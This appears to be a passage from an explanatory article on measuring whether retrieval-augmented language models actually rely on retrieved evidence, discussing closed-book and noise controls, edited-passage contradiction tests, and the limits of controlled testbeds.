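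When the passage and the model's own knowledge support the same answer, such as "Berlin" in the example of Germany's capital, the model gives that answer even without the passage. The answer therefore fails the first condition, and retrieval gets no credit. This is correct if the evaluator wants to know whether retrieval improved the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model would follow the passage if someone changed it. Measuring that dependence still requires the contradiction test.

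The first condition also needs a precise definition of "without the evidence". Llama 3.1 8B named Kaepernick's team closed-book but declined to answer when given unhelpful passages. If the evaluator compares those passages with a gold one, the model fails without the evidence and would very probably succeed with it, so retrieval seems to have supplied a fact that the model already knew. The test should require the model to fail repeatedly in both the closed-book and noise arms, since one failure doesn't show that it couldn't answer. The edited passage checks the second condition. If the model switches to the planted team, the content of the passage changed the answer, so the improvement can't have come merely from a longer or better-formed prompt.

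### What the controls leave in place

An edited passage is never quite the same as a real one with different facts because, as in the conflict tests, it may keep clues to the original answer or be hard to believe. *FIDES* uses plausible substitutes, which helps, but whether a substitute is plausible to a model depends on what the model has learned. Invented names avoid contradicting what the model has learned, but they make the whole passage unlike anything in the training data.

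Tests resemble ordinary use less as evaluators control more of the conditions. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) built 2,391 questions with sufficient, insufficient and conflicting evidence, and altered names to keep models from answering from memory. It describes the result as a diagnostic testbed, not a replacement for more natural tests. Real prompts may contain four half-relevant passages and an outdated one, a mix that a two-by-two design does not cover. Fixing the passages also removes an agent's choices, such as whether to search again after poor results.

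Randomising passages in a live system would use real questions and unedited text. However, someone would still have to judge whether each answer is right, and Behnam and Wang warn that random passages could make some users' answers worse.
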